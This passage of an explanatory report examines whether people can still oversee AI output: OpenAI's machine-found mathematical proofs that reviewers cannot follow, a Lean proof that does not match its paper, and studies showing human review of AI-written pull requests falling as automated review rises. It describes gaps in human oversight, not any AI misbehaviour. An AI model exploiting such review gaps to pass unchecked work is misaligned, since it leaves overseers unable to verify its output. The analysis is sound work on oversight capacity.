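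Even a correct formal proof may not match the paper that people read. On 8 September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for moving fluids always have well-behaved solutions. Mint reports that the model found it in about 88 hours, and that formalising and verifying it took another 17. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge showed four weeks after publication that the formal proof, written in the language Lean, doesn't match the one in the paper. Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

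The Lean proof may be enough for an overseer who only needs to know whether the theorem is true. Someone who wants to understand why it's true will naturally read the paper, but the computer hasn't checked the paper's argument.

Some readers couldn't follow the October manuscripts. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), written by a mathematician, describes a senior colleague who found the paper on one of his favourite problems unintelligible. The colleague said that as a journal editor he would have put it "straight into the bin". The writer also asked GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, about the release and got the reply that at least one high-profile result was "a serious hallucination". A correct proof could get either response, so neither shows that the mathematics is wrong.

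### Code written faster than people review it

Software companies have a similar problem with work their reviewers can usually understand. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) is a study of a company that set out in June 2025 to double its programmers' output with AI. It covered 196,212 *pull requests*, proposed code changes that a colleague normally reviews before they take effect. By April 2026, the number of pull requests had grown to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers to only 1.5 times.

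The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The share with a substantive review, meaning that a person wrote at least one comment, fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated review rose from about 19% to 84%.

People did more substantive reviews, even though the share of pull requests that received one fell. For every 100 pull requests at the start, there were about 310 at the end, and the number with a substantive review rose from 39 to 65. But the number that no person reviewed rose from 11 to 99. Pull requests also got longer, with the median rising from 35 to 61 changed lines.

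The quality of the company's code doesn't seem to have dropped suddenly. The share of changes that programmers later reversed stayed about the same, and authors were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. Automated review may have caught what people used to catch, or many of the earlier human reviews may have achieved little. Problems may also not have appeared yet, since He and colleagues point out that their measures miss some defects and don't show whether the code will be hard to maintain.

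This was a single, unusually enthusiastic company. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) looked at 224 organisations and found a less consistent pattern. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no sign of AI use, and the rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for those that did. Weighting the results by contributor removed the difference. Among what the paper calls "fleet operators", however, the rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. Human review may therefore be declining mainly where people automate most heavily.

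### Buying hours and gaining understanding

Reviewers can lack time or understanding, and money helps much more with a lack of time. The software company could hire more reviewers to give 39% of its pull requests a substantive review again. It would need about 121 such reviews for every 65 it does now, or nearly twice as many. That would be expensive but possible, because plenty of programmers can read this kind of code.

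Extra hours can also solve part of the problem in mathematics. If a careful review takes 200 hours, reviewing all 722 manuscripts would take 144,400 hours, or about 72 working years. A few hundred mathematicians could do that in a few months if they already knew the right fields, but some fields have very few experts.

In late October, OpenAI announced that its model had disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely accepted limit on how fast computers can solve certain problems, and asked outside experts to examine and explain the result. SMARTmania's *Umělá inteligence prý vyvrátila klíčovou hypotézu z roku 1999* reports that these experts include two of the people who proposed the hypothesis in 1999. The experts stressed that taking part didn't mean they had certified the result.

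OpenAI also gave five physicists a 1,147-page proof about the equations behind particle physics, and wants to be convinced that it is correct before releasing it. At an hour per page, one reader would need about seven months of full-time work. The five could divide the pages and finish in six weeks, but then none of them would have followed the whole argument. Hiring more readers would make each one's part smaller, and wouldn't help with a step that none of them understood.

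Understanding a subject also takes time, but it is harder to speed up by adding people. Ten students can't split a five-year doctorate and finish it in six months, because each has to learn most of the same material in order. By the time they finish, the model that wrote the proof may be in use on other subjects.

A lack of time and a lack of expertise can look the same from outside. At the software company, people approved about half of all pull requests without comment, both before and after the increase in AI-written code. Some of these reviewers may have had no questions, some may not have had time to read the change, and others may have read it without understanding it. As with AI models, the company could test which they lacked by supplying each. It could give some reviewers an extra day with a sample of these changes and others an hour with a specialist, and see which group found more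 problems.
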